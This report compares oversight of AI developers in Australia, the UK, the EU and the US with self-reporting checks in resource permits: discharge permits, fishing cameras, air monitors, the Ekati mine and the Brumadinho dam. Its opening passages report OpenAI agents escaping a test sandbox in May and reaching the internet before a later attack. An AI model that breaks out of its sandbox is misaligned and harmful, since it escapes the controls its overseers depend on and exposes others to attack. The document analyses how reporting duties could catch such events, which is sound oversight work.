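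OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a law on reporting breaches by their agents. Kwon also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and monitor models more closely during training. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. OpenAI's experience would be useful, but ministers should expect the company to prefer definitions that suit it, because it may have to report under the rules.

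The new regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which would assess models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people with the necessary skills would come from. It wants the government to set capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of the government's own systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. If agencies detected more break-ins themselves, they would depend less on developers to report them.

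The government has published the Rapid Review's recommendations but not the full report, which Albanese attributed to national security. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare the review's account of the breach with OpenAI's.

### The House of Commons committee

On 18 November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the report's findings.

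Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can stop staff from raising concerns. If a contract penalised speaking out, a regulator might not hear about an event like the May escape even when several engineers knew of it.

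The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with legal powers to require independent verification and to pause high-risk training and testing. The regulator could also prohibit deployment or suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee would keep the Institute as a technical adviser and leave ministers to decide which risks society should accept.

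Its proposals would cover models in development as well as those in use. Under such a law, OpenAI might have had to report in late May that its models had reached the internet, and a regulator could have paused the tests until the company secured the sandbox. This assumes that the definition of a near miss covered the escape, that the team's observation reached whoever files the reports, and that the regulator understood its importance within the 46 days before the attack.

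A duty to report near misses could also produce far more reports than officials can read. Agents that try many routes to a goal may run into access controls constantly, and a developer could comply by sending thousands of trivial cases. The regulator might ask for immediate notice when an agent escapes its test environment, and for periodic totals of failed attempts. It would still need staff who could tell which changes in those totals were worth investigating.

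The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. Ministers conventionally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

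## Discharge permits and fishing licences: how self-reported data are checked

Environmental regulators have depended on self-reported data for decades. Mines in the United States sample their own wastewater, and Australian fishing crews log their own catch. Outsiders can also measure pollution and count fish, so researchers have tested how accurate such reports are and which checks improve them.

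### What a US discharge permit requires

Under the Clean Water Act, a mine or factory needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency to discharge pollutants from a pipe or similar source into US waters. The permit is an approval in the strict sense, because the discharge is illegal without it. The standard permit conditions are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

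Each limit is normally a number. For a mine that discharges continuously, the permit usually sets a maximum for any single day and another for the monthly average. The mine has to test its water by methods the EPA has approved. If an approved method can detect the pollutant at the level of the limit, the mine must use one that does, so it can't report "none detected" after using a cheap test that would miss a breach.

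The mine takes its own samples, which must be representative of what it discharges. It must record who took each sample, where and when, and who analysed it and by what method, and keep these records for at least three years. If it uses an approved method to test more often than the permit requires, it must report the extra results too, so it cannot submit only the best ones.

Permit holders send their results to the authority on a standard form, the Discharge Monitoring Report. Each permit sets how often they must report, which is at least once a year. The reports are public, and the act allows citizens to sue polluters, so a neighbour downstream could use a mine's own figures against it in court.

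The eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports* requires a senior officer of the company, or someone that officer has authorised in writing, to sign each report. The signer certifies "under penalty of law" that the information is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, based on their own inquiry of the people who gathered it. A knowingly false statement can bring a fine of up to $10,000, six months in prison, or both, and tampering with monitoring equipment can bring two years in prison.

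The permit also requires incident reports and change notices. If a breach may endanger health or the environment, the company must tell the authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must also send a written report within five days, covering the cause, the exact times and what it is doing to prevent a recurrence. The same deadlines apply to any breach of the daily maximum for toxic pollutants that the permit lists for this purpose. The company can report other breaches in its next monitoring report. If it later finds that it sent wrong information or left out relevant facts, it must promptly correct them.

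The company must notify the authority before altering the site in a way that could significantly change or increase its pollution, and before making any change that may lead to a breach. Mines must also report toxic pollutants that their permit doesn't limit, once a discharge exceeds a set level, which is at least 100 micrograms per litre for routine discharges. This lets the authority learn about substances that nobody had thought of when writing the permit.

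One condition rewards prompt reporting. An "upset" is an exceptional and unintended breach caused by something beyond the company's reasonable control. A company can cite an upset as a defence against penalties for breaching some types of limit, but only if it gave notice within 24 hours and can show that it was running the site properly. In the self-reporting model, this defence lowers R, which is what a company loses by coming forward, for companies that took care.

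Inspectors can enter the site, copy records, examine equipment and take their own samples. The authority can also ask for any information it needs to check compliance. A company that breaks a condition faces civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, and knowing violations can lead to prison. The permit lasts at most five years, and the company then needs a new one to keep discharging. The authority can change or terminate a permit early for cause.

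### One month at a copper mine

In this invented example, a mine's permit limits copper in the water it discharges to 0.30 milligrams per litre on any day and a monthly average of 0.15. The permit also requires a sample every Tuesday and includes copper on the 24-hour list.

| Date in March 2027 | Copper (mg per litre) | Reason for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 | 0.10 | Required |
| Tuesday 9 | 0.11 | Required |
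| Tuesday 16 | 0.34 | Required |
| Thursday 18 | 0.23 | Extra test |
| Tuesday 23 | 0.12 | Required |
| Tuesday 30 | 0.06 | Required |

At 10 am on Thursday 18 March, the laboratory sends the mine the result for 16 March. The reading is above the daily limit, so the mine has until 10 am on Friday to telephone the authority and until Tuesday 23 March to send a written report. The mine also takes an extra sample on Thursday to find out whether the problem has passed.

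The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines the monthly average as the sum of all the daily results divided by the number of days measured. The five required samples average 0.146, which is within the limit. The mine also has to include Thursday's result, which raises the average to 0.16, a second breach. It explains this breach when it files its monitoring report.

Counting every extra test also lets the mine manipulate the average. If it took two more samples on days when the water was clean, and each came to 0.09, the average would fall to 0.1425 and the second breach would disappear. Samples picked for that reason would not be representative, but an official would have to notice the pattern and prove it. Later samples would not remove the breach of 16 March.

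The mine measured its water on six of 31 days. If it had released its dirtiest water on Wednesdays, the required samples could have missed it, even though every reported figure was true. An inspector who visited on a Wednesday might have detected it. The standard conditions give inspectors the right to visit but set no minimum number of visits.

### The Gujarat auditors

Outside audits are one way to check self-reported data. Industrial plants in Gujarat already had environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment did not cover mining or other resource extraction.

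Duflo's team randomly assigned plants to either the existing system or a reformed one. In the reformed system, plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements as a check. Assigning plants at random makes the comparison more convincing, because plants that volunteer for strict auditing may be cleaner to begin with.

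Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. An official could sometimes suspect this from the reports alone. If the limit were 100, and auditors reported readings between 95 and 99 for most plants but between 101 and 105 for almost none, they would probably be adjusting their figures, because real readings rarely drop off so sharply at a legal limit.

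The reformed system made auditors much less likely to falsely report that a plant was complying. Plants could no longer count on a favourable report, so they had more reason to clean up, and they reduced their pollution even though the legal standards had not changed.

The experiment changed several features of the audits at once, so the main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. In the terms used for the Illinois auditors, central payment and random assignment lower G, the gain from leniency, and repeat measurements raise r, the chance of being caught. A regulator that copied only one of these features might get a smaller effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and plants and auditors might find new ways to cooperate over a longer period.

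China has tried something similar with monitoring firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a reform in which companies bid for contracts to run the air monitoring stations in clusters of cities. Under the rules, six firms from a pool of national equipment suppliers would each receive two contracts. Part of each firm's job was to keep local officials from interfering with the data. A city that cannot choose its monitoring firm can still pressure it or befriend its staff, which is the risk of capture the paper's title refers to.

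### Cameras on Australian fishing boats

Fishers in Australia's federally managed fisheries must record what they keep, what they throw back and any contact with protected animals such as seabirds and dolphins. Officials used to check these logbooks by sending observers to sea. Observers are expensive, and the boats that carry them are not a random sample. In July 2015 the fisheries authority began using cameras and sensors instead of observers in two fisheries. Boats in one catch tuna and swordfish off the east coast on longlines, which carry many baited hooks, and boats in the other catch gummy shark in the south, largely with gillnets.

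The cameras record fishing activity, and analysts on shore aim to review 10 percent of each boat's hauls and compare the footage with the logbook. The fishers receive feedback. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared logbooks from the system's first two years with those from the six years before it. They included only boats that fished in every one of those years, which left 28 of 66 longline boats and 16 of 59 gillnet boats. They adjusted for the amount of fishing by dividing each count by the number of hooks or the length of net.

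| Logbook entry | Before cameras | With cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longline boats** | | | |
| Target fish kept, per 1,000 hooks | 19.3 | 19.7 | Not significant |
| Target fish thrown back, per 1,000 hooks | 0.70 | 1.37 | About double |
| Unwanted species thrown back, per 1,000 hooks | 3.1 | 6.9 | More than double |
| Seabirds, per million hooks | 0.6 | 5.4 | 9 times |
| Turtles, per million hooks | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
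| **Gillnet boats** | | | |
| Gummy shark kept, per km of net | 12.7 | 14.6 | Not significant |
| Gummy shark thrown back, per km of net | 0.07 | 0.19 | Nearly triple |
| Dolphins, per 1,000 km of net | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11 times |
| Seals and sea lions, per 1,000 km of net | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 times |

The reported number of target fish kept hardly changed on longline boats. Officials already had an independent check on those fish when the boat landed them. The entries that rose sharply were for animals that never reached port, which only the crew had seen until then.

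Emery and his co-authors had no comparison group of similar boats without cameras, so other changes could explain part of the rise. More fish may have been available, or some crews may have fished differently. But landings had stayed steady, and so many species are unlikely to have become easier to catch at once. Turtles, seabirds and dolphins also breed too slowly for their populations to have grown several times over in two years. Emery and his co-authors conclude that the cameras probably changed what fishers wrote down, especially on the longline boats.

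Some entries rose, but reported contact with protected sharks didn't increase in either fishery, and gillnet boats reported no significant increase in seabirds or in unwanted species thrown back. Managers may have contributed to the result for discards. They had told the gillnet industry that dolphins and sea lions were the priority, and six months after the cameras arrived they said they would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish. The authority later withdrew that tolerance.

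Earlier evidence from observers also suggests heavy underreporting. In an Australian sardine fishery, fishers reported 3.6 percent of the occasions on which observers saw nets encircle dolphins, and 1.9 percent of the deaths. Off South Australia, gillnet boats reported 27 contacts with dolphins in one year after monitoring increased, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined.

Some reporting errors are honest mistakes. In Hawaii, crews missed blue sharks because they were too busy to record them, and overcounted blue marlin because they confused it with similar fish. In later Australian records, covering five years of longline fishing, cameras and logbooks still agree more closely on fish kept than on fish thrown back, and more closely on seabirds as a group than on particular species such as the wandering albatross. Heavier penalties would not teach crews to identify species,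 but feedback from the analysts might.

### Air quality when the monitors are off

Air pollution monitors in the United States test whether a county meets national standards. Government agencies, rather than polluters, are responsible for the monitoring, but many of the monitors for particulate matter (soot and other fine particles) run only one day in six. The EPA publishes each year's schedule in advance, so a factory manager or local official can look up which days the monitors will run.

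*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the days between them. The satellite measured particles in the air over areas of 10 by 10 kilometres, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. It detected 1.6 percent less pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

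The gap was small on average, but it was over 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal standard, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. A county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so the gap was largest when a bad reading would have hurt the county most.

In a simplified example, suppose the standard is an average of 15 units, the air contains 15.7 units on unmonitored days, and it contains 7 percent less, or 14.6, on monitored days. The monitor reports 14.6 and the county passes. The true average over six days is

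(5 × 15.7 + 14.6) ÷ 6 = 15.5,

so the county should have failed. The real test used a three-year average, and gaps of that size occurred only at critical times, so the effect on official results would usually be smaller.

Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor closed. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so these tests make it very likely that people were responding to the monitoring schedule. The evidence also suggests they cut pollution on monitored days, rather than moving it to the days in between. If so, monitoring more often should make the air cleaner and the data more accurate.

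The study does not identify who cut back or prove what they intended. Zou did find that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitored day. An official concerned only with residents' health would have no reason to care whether the monitor was on, so at least some warnings were probably meant to protect the county's record. Zou had no evidence about any particular official's motives.

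The evidence on companies is weaker still. Counties with the largest gaps tended to have many wood product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they could cut production for a day fairly easily. Large gaps were also highly correlated with mining, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. But a correlation across counties cannot show that any particular mine changed its operations.

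A September 2025 report described by Oil & Gas Watch reached a similar conclusion. Nearly 36 percent of sites that do not monitor daily had worse air, on average, on days when the monitor was off. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because chance could leave many sites with slightly worse air on those days. The report cautioned that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site" but did show a risk of underreported pollution.

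### Which checks improved reporting

Independent measurement has the strongest support. Satellites exposed the gap in air quality, cameras changed what fishers wrote in their logbooks, and repeat tests were part of the reform in Gujarat. The measurement doesn't have to be continuous or perfect, but the person reporting must not control it. The US mine takes its own samples and reports them under criminal penalty, so the authority still needs some measurements of its own to know whether the threat works.

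Recording more data may achieve little if nobody compares it with the reports. Emery and colleagues cite a trial of cameras on longline boats in the waters of Palau, a Pacific island country, where reported catches and discards did not differ significantly between boats with and without cameras. The Palau trial had no random audits of the logbooks and gave the boats no feedback, although crews could in theory have been punished. The two fisheries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the audits mattered more than the cameras.

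A random audit can work even when it covers only a small share of the records. If analysts review 10 of a boat's 100 hauls, their chance of seeing at least one false entry depends on how many entries are false.

| False entries in 100 hauls | Chance that the audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 90% |

Like a random sample of AI test runs, the audit would probably miss a single hidden event, but it works against habitual underreporting because the camera also records the other 90 hauls and the crew cannot know in advance which hauls analysts will review. One-in-six-day air monitoring covers a larger share of days, about 17 percent, but everyone knows the days in advance. Choosing them at random and keeping them secret would remove most of the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days, without requiring more measurements.

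The Gujarat experiment provides good evidence for paying auditors in a way the audited firm doesn't control, but it tested this only in combination with the other reforms. The Australian cameras avoided part of the same problem because the fisheries authority, not the boat's owner, ran the review.

The case for public data is more indirect, since none of these studies isolates the effect of publishing reports. Because the official monitoring schedule was public, Zou could compare it with satellite images without asking permission. But polluters could also use the schedule to see when nobody would be measuring. Regulators can publish the results while keeping the dates of future checks secret.

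### Costs and gaps

Better monitoring of air pollution would be fairly cheap. According to 1993 EPA figures cited by Zou, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the less frequent schedule to daily monitoring would add about $12 million a year to the whole network's $48 million cost. The EPA had rejected random monitoring dates because of the administrative cost, and some states had objected to paying for more frequent monitoring.

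Cameras replaced only part of what observers did. The authority put observers back on boats in the southern fishery in 2017, mainly to collect biological samples for estimating the age of fish. Boats that fished for only a few weeks a year did not need cameras. The Australian system also had no general standard for how accurate a logbook must be, and no set penalty for a poor one. In a Canadian fishery with such a standard, crews save money by keeping accurate records, because a boat with unsatisfactory records may have to pay for a full review of its footage or for an observer on board.

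Discharge permits leave wider gaps between checks. For many industrial sites that discharge only rainwater run-off, the eCFR requires the company to inspect its own site annually and keep the results on file for three years. At inactive mines where annual inspections are impracticable, the permit may require a registered engineer to certify compliance only once every three years. A leak that began just after one certification could go unnoticed for almost three years.

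## Mining approvals: standing monitors, security deposits and a failed certification

A mine leaves behind open pits, waste rock and tailings, the ground-up waste from processing ore. These can cause harm long after the mine stops earning money, so some governments require outside monitoring and a clean-up fund as well as reports from the company. The Ekati diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories has had outside monitoring and a clean-up fund since the 1990s. Its owner's insolvency in 2026 showed how they work when a company cannot pay. At Brumadinho in Brazil, an outside firm certified a tailings dam that collapsed four months later.

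### The 1997 agreement and its monitoring agency

The Ekati diamond mine lies about 300 kilometres northeast of Yellowknife. According to O'Reilly (2009), in *The Role of the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency in Closure Planning*, the federal review ran from 1994 to 1996, the mine was approved with conditions in 1997, and production began in 1998. The mine needed a water licence, land leases and other permits. The federal and territorial governments also signed a contract with the company, then BHP Diamonds, on matters that the permits and statutes did not cover. The *Consolidated Environmental Agreement for the Ekati Diamond Project* (2019) contains the contract's terms as amended up to 2018. The contract is legally binding, but a statute or permit prevails if it conflicts with the contract.

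The agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, a non-profit that acts as a public watchdog over both the company and its regulators. According to the agency's own history, its creation helped meet Indigenous communities' need for an impartial and knowledgeable third party, since the mine would affect their traditional lands.

The agency's board has seven members. Indigenous organisations appoint four, and the company and the two governments jointly appoint three after consulting those organisations. The joint appointees cannot be employees of the company or either government. No member represents whoever appointed them.

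The company pays for the agency. For each of the first two years, the budget was C$450,000, with the company contributing C$350,000 and one of the governments C$100,000. After that, the company alone had to provide "adequate financial resources". It negotiates the budget with the agency based on a work plan, normally for two years at a time. If they can't agree, they consult the governments, and an unresolved dispute can go to mediation and then binding arbitration. The company therefore has some influence over the agency's money, but it cannot simply stop paying or replace the board after a critical report. By contrast, the AI developers that Illinois will require to hire auditors can change auditors every year.

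The company must also give the agency its monitoring data, on a schedule and in formats developed in consultation with the agency. The company and both governments must provide any other information the agency needs, if they reasonably can. The agency keeps a public collection of data, studies and reports.

The agency makes recommendations but cannot order the company to do anything. The company or government that receives a recommendation must consider it seriously and give written reasons if it rejects it. The agency can also take part in licensing hearings and disputes, and it can ask the territorial environment minister to find one of the company's plans inadequate. The minister may then send the company a report listing the faults, and the company has 60 days to revise the plan, replace it or explain why it shouldn't have to.

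### Reports, plans and action levels

The company must report every year whether it has complied with the agreement and its permits, and include supporting data and a plain-English summary. Every third year, it must also compare the mine's actual effects with those predicted before approval. A regulator can use that comparison to judge both the original assessment and the company's conduct.

Each annual report goes through a review with fixed periods.

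| Step | Time allowed | Latest date if everyone receives the report on 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| The agency, Indigenous organisations and federal government comment | 45 days | 14 June |
| The minister decides whether the report is deficient | 90 days | 29 July |
| The company replies and sends a revised report | 60 days from the minister's findings | 27 September |

The company also needs management plans for waste, wildlife, air quality, fish and other aquatic life, and several other subjects. It must update them as it learns more and fully consider the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples alongside other scientific knowledge. The minister can reopen a plan at any time.

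The Wek'èezhìi Land and Water Board, the regional water regulator, administers the water licence. The company reports water measurements to the board every month and progress on closure every year. The company also monitors downstream lakes for changes in water, fish, plankton and the small animals on the lake bed.

This effects monitoring uses action levels, which are results that require a response before serious harm occurs. Suppose, for example, that a metal becomes harmful to fish at 20 micrograms per litre.

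| Action level | Concentration (micrograms per litre) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | Confirm the result and investigate the cause |
| Medium | 12 | Propose ways to reduce the metal |
| High | 16 | Carry out stronger measures |

A reading of 9 would start an investigation even though it was well below the harmful level. The company would write a response plan, and outsiders could comment on the proposed measures. In October 2025 the agency's directors discussed Ekati's response plans for fish, plankton and lake-bed animals, according to the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *122nd Board Meeting, Summary of Discussion, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025).

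An action level is useful only if it is low enough to leave time to respond. It also depends on regular measurements, which the company still makes or pays for.

### A summary that left out licence breaches

The company's annual report for 2024 gives an example of outside comment before a change. The company submitted the report in May 2025. In July the agency found the main report satisfactory but the summary unsatisfactory. Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025) lists four faults:

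- it omitted cases in which the mine had exceeded limits in its water licence;
- it said too little about elevated mercury and selenium in fish;
- it left out results on acid deposition and incinerator emissions;
- it gave inconsistent dates for discharges from King Pond.

On 24 October, 98 days after the agency's letter, the company sent regulators and the agency a revised version, the *2024 Annual Water Licence and Environmental Agreement Report* (2025), with a revised plain-language summary. The timing suggests that outside review contributed to the revision, but doesn't show which comments led to which changes. The revision changed what the company reported, and is not evidence that the mine polluted less.

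Even so, the omission mattered because many residents would read only the summary. The agency could spot what was missing because it had the full report and the staff to read it.

The system worked less well as the company ran short of money. In its *Surveillance Network Program (SNP) Monthly Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026) for February 2026, Arctic Canadian Diamond Company, by then the mine's owner, postponed its water chemistry results until the March report "due to financial constraints". Regulators therefore had February's figures for water flow and volume but had to wait to learn what the water contained. The agreement lets the minister spend the company's security deposit to remedy a breach, but usually only after 30 days' notice, so this power could not easily have prevented a one-month gap.

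In May, when the company was already in court, the agency found the company's three-yearly report unsatisfactory too. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Environmental Impact Report 2025, Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026) identifies significant gaps in the results for 2022–24, particularly on air, water, fish health and caribou. The Tłı̨chǫ Government's *Environmental Impact Report 2022-2024, Review Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026) raises concerns about delays in restoring land around the Pigeon pit.

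### Insolvency and the security deposit

Arctic Canadian obtained court protection from its creditors on 1 May 2026. In *Arctic Canadian Diamond Company Ltd. files for CCAA protection* (2026), its parent company, Burgundy Diamond Mines, blamed US tariffs, weak demand for diamonds and rising fuel costs. The Canadian Press' *Receiver appointed to oversee winding down of Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T* (2026) reports that no viable buyer emerged and that in July PricewaterhouseCoopers became the receiver, the firm in charge of winding down the mine.

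The 1997 agreement had provided for this by requiring the company to build up a security deposit with the government, starting with C$500,000 and rising over ten years to about C$11.1 million. A related company had to guarantee a further C$20 million. This was in addition to any security under the water licence. Every two years the company had to update its estimate of clean-up costs so that the parties could adjust the deposit. If the company became insolvent, the minister could take the whole deposit immediately and without notice.

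By 2026 the total security for the mine was far larger, at C$326 million according to Niemuth (2026) in *Gov't consultations underway on shutdown of N.W.T.'s Ekati diamond mine watchdog*. In May the parent company reported about US$95 million in cash, which the territorial government held on trust, and about US$140 million in bonds from insurers (Burgundy Diamond Mines' *Update on operations and CCAA process* (2026)). An insurer that issues such a bond promises to pay if the mining company fails to clean up.

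This money is now paying for closure, so the territory does not have to rely on an insolvent company to fund it. Blake (2026), in *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty*, reports that territorial officials and the head of the water board have said they are confident it will cover the full cost. But the only closure plan is an interim one from December 2022, according to Global News' *Jobs hang in the balance as Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T. closing*. A final plan for the site, which has ten open pits, six piles of waste rock and more than 200 kilometres of roads, could change the estimate.

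Let *C* be the actual cost of closure and *S* the security. If C is larger than S, the public has to find

C − S.

If closure cost 25 percent more than the security, for example, the total would be C$407.5 million and the shortfall C$81.5 million. The agreement lets the territory claim costs above its deposit from the company as a debt, but the territory may recover little if the company is insolvent.

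Other continuing duties also survived the insolvency, so a receiver can face much the same scrutiny as the company it replaces. In August a regulator accused the receiver of "direct non-compliance" over its response to an emulsion dump at the site. After a meeting, the regulator said it was satisfied and withdrew part of its complaint (Williams, 2026, *Regulator says it’s now satisfied over PwC Ekati emulsion dump response*).

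### Whether the watchdog should outlast the company

The security also pays for the monitoring agency, since the agency's usual funder is insolvent. In late September the two governments asked Indigenous organisations whether to end the agreement and dissolve the agency. The governments argued that this would let them use the money "more effectively" for remediation (Blake, 2026, *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog*).

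Doing without the agency might save a significant amount. If it cost C$1 million a year and closure took 20 years, it would use C$20 million, about 6 percent of the security. The water board would also continue to regulate the site.

Marc Casas, the agency's executive director, argues that its knowledge of the mine can prevent costly mistakes. He has an interest in the agency's survival, but his argument has some weight because the territory now manages the closure and, under the agreement, its own minister approves the closure plan. Casas adds that the territory is under pressure to limit costs and will no longer provide technical advice for the water board's reviews. Without the agency, the board would have fewer experts outside the territorial government to question the plan.

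The governments would also have to deal with the agreement's wording, which provides for the agency to exist until the clean-up and any later monitoring are complete. Before amending the section on the agency, the parties must either get unanimous consent from the agency's board or hold public meetings and try in good faith to reach a consensus with Indigenous organisations. Ending the whole agreement early may raise different legal questions.

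In October a member of the territorial legislature called for the funding to continue, but a minister replied that the government faced "tough decisions" (Blake 2026, *Minister says ‘tough decisions’ must be made over Ekati funds*). The governments had not announced a decision when the agency held its annual meeting on 13 November.

### The certified dam at Brumadinho

Unlike Ekati's monitors, who are a standing body, the engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho worked under contract to the mine's owner, the Brazilian company Vale. The dam, at an iron ore mine, collapsed on 25 January 2019. The tailings buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. Victims' families count 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant.

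The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. Engineers judge stability partly by the factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength available ÷ strength needed to stand.

A dam with a safety factor of 1.0 is on the point of failure. Prosecutors say that TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated about 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. A factor of 1.09 leaves a margin of 9 percent, and engineers cannot always measure the strength of old tailings that precisely.

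Engineers hired by Vale's lawyers found in December 2019 that the dam had failed through liquefaction, but they did not decide who was responsible. They also found that the dam's monitoring instruments had given no clear warning, so more frequent readings from the same instruments might not have saved anyone. That made the judgement about the dam's margin of safety especially important.

The evidence of commercial pressure comes mainly from emails and witness statements. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that the dam might fail its assessment and that he expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign. After the collapse he told police that he had felt pressure from a Vale manager. Prosecutors also allege that Vale replaced another firm that had refused to certify the dam. This evidence is serious, but a criminal court still has to decide what it proves about each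 defendant.

In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The defendants deny the charges, and TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. The case moved to the federal courts, where prosecutors filed the charges again in 2023. In 2024 an appeals court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case, and prosecutors challenged that decision. The federal court scheduled witness hearings to begin in 2026. After the hearings, a judge will decide whether the remaining defendants should face a jury.

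Vale has paid large sums in civil cases without a criminal verdict. In 2021 it agreed to a 37.7 billion reais settlement (then about $7 billion) with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through unreliable stability certificates. Vale settled that case for $55.9 million in 2023, so the accusation never went to trial.

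If the allegations about pressure are correct, the certifiers had much the same incentive to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. Even an enormous penalty for a wrong certificate could have little influence on an engineer who thought a collapse unlikely.

### What the tailings standard changed

After Brumadinho, the International Council on Mining and Metals (an industry body), the UN Environment Programme and Principles for Responsible Investment (a network of investors) responded by launching the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. The standard is voluntary unless a government or contract makes it binding, but the council's member companies committed to follow it.

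| Safeguard | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Engineer of record | A named, qualified engineer takes continuing responsibility for checking that the facility's design, construction and performance meet the required standards |
| Independent reviewers | A review board examines the most dangerous facilities; a single senior reviewer may be enough for others |
| Periodic safety review | An outside contractor reviews the most dangerous facilities at least every five years and others at least every ten |
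| Public disclosure | The company publishes information on each facility's risks, the main review findings and its progress on recommendations |

The danger rating depends on the harm a collapse could cause, including how many people it could kill, and not on how likely a collapse is. A well-built dam above a village can therefore require more review than a weaker one in an empty valley.

Several of the rules address commercial pressure. A senior executive responsible for tailings must choose the engineer of record, and purchasing staff can only advise, which makes it harder to select an engineer mainly on price. The contractor for a periodic safety review cannot carry out the next one at the same facility, so it has less reason to please the company to get rehired. The company must also protect staff and contractors who report safety concerns.

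The standard does not go as far as the Gujarat reform, because the mining company still chooses and pays its engineers and reviewers. A contractor barred from the next safety review could still hope for other work from the same company. The intervals between reviews are also long. TÜV SÜD had assessed the Brumadinho dam months before it collapsed, so a review every five years helps only if the reviewer is more willing to report a bad result.

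The council's members promised that their most dangerous facilities would meet the standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. Companies assess themselves first, so a claim to have met either deadline is self-reported until an outside assessor checks it. The Global Tailings Management Institute, launched in January 2025, is meant to oversee independent audits across the industry. Companies outside the council made no such promise, and an average based only on members would be a poor guide to the dams of non-members.

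The standard also calls for companies to confirm that they can afford to close their facilities, even earlier than planned, but it doesn't require them to deposit the money with a government. After Ekati's owner became insolvent, the territory could use cash and insurers' bonds, whereas a statement from the owner that it could afford the work would have been worth very little.

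## How AI duties compare with resource permits

Under both AI rules and resource permits, the company usually takes the measurements. The regimes differ more in who can check the figures and what the authority can do about a bad one.

| Point | AI cases | Resource cases |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | China: a public AI service. US: two Anthropic models, by lifting an export control. EU, California, New York, Illinois: nothing | Discharge permit: pollution from one site. Australian fisheries: fishing by licensed operators. Ekati: a mine, with conditions |
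| What is measured, and in what unit | China: percent of acceptable answers. EU: capability, on tiers each company defines. Illinois: compliance with the company's own framework | Discharge permit: milligrams per litre. Fisheries: animals per 1,000 hooks or km of net. Brumadinho: a factor of safety |
| Who measures | The developer; Chinese and US officials have also run tests | The mine or the crew; for US air quality, government agencies |
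| Who re-checks | EU: evaluators the company picks, and the AI Office if it chooses. Illinois: an auditor the company picks. California, New York: nobody has to | Discharge permit: inspectors. Fisheries: analysts with camera footage. Ekati: a standing agency. Gujarat after reform: auditors assigned at random |
| What the public sees | China: a list of services. EU: at most summaries of the safety reports. US states: frameworks and release reports; in Illinois, redacted audits too | Discharge permit: every monitoring report. Ekati: a public collection of data and reviews |
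| What triggers a new review | EU: a change or event that undermines the safety case. China: an "important" update. California, New York: a substantial modification. Illinois: each year | Discharge permit: expiry within five years, or a planned change to the site. Ekati: yearly reports and action levels |
| Money held in advance | None | Ekati: C$326 million. Standard discharge conditions: none |
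| Whether permission can be withdrawn | China: officials can suspend a service. US: Commerce can reimpose licensing, on disputed authority. EU: the Commission can order a recall. US states: no | Discharge permit: yes, for cause |

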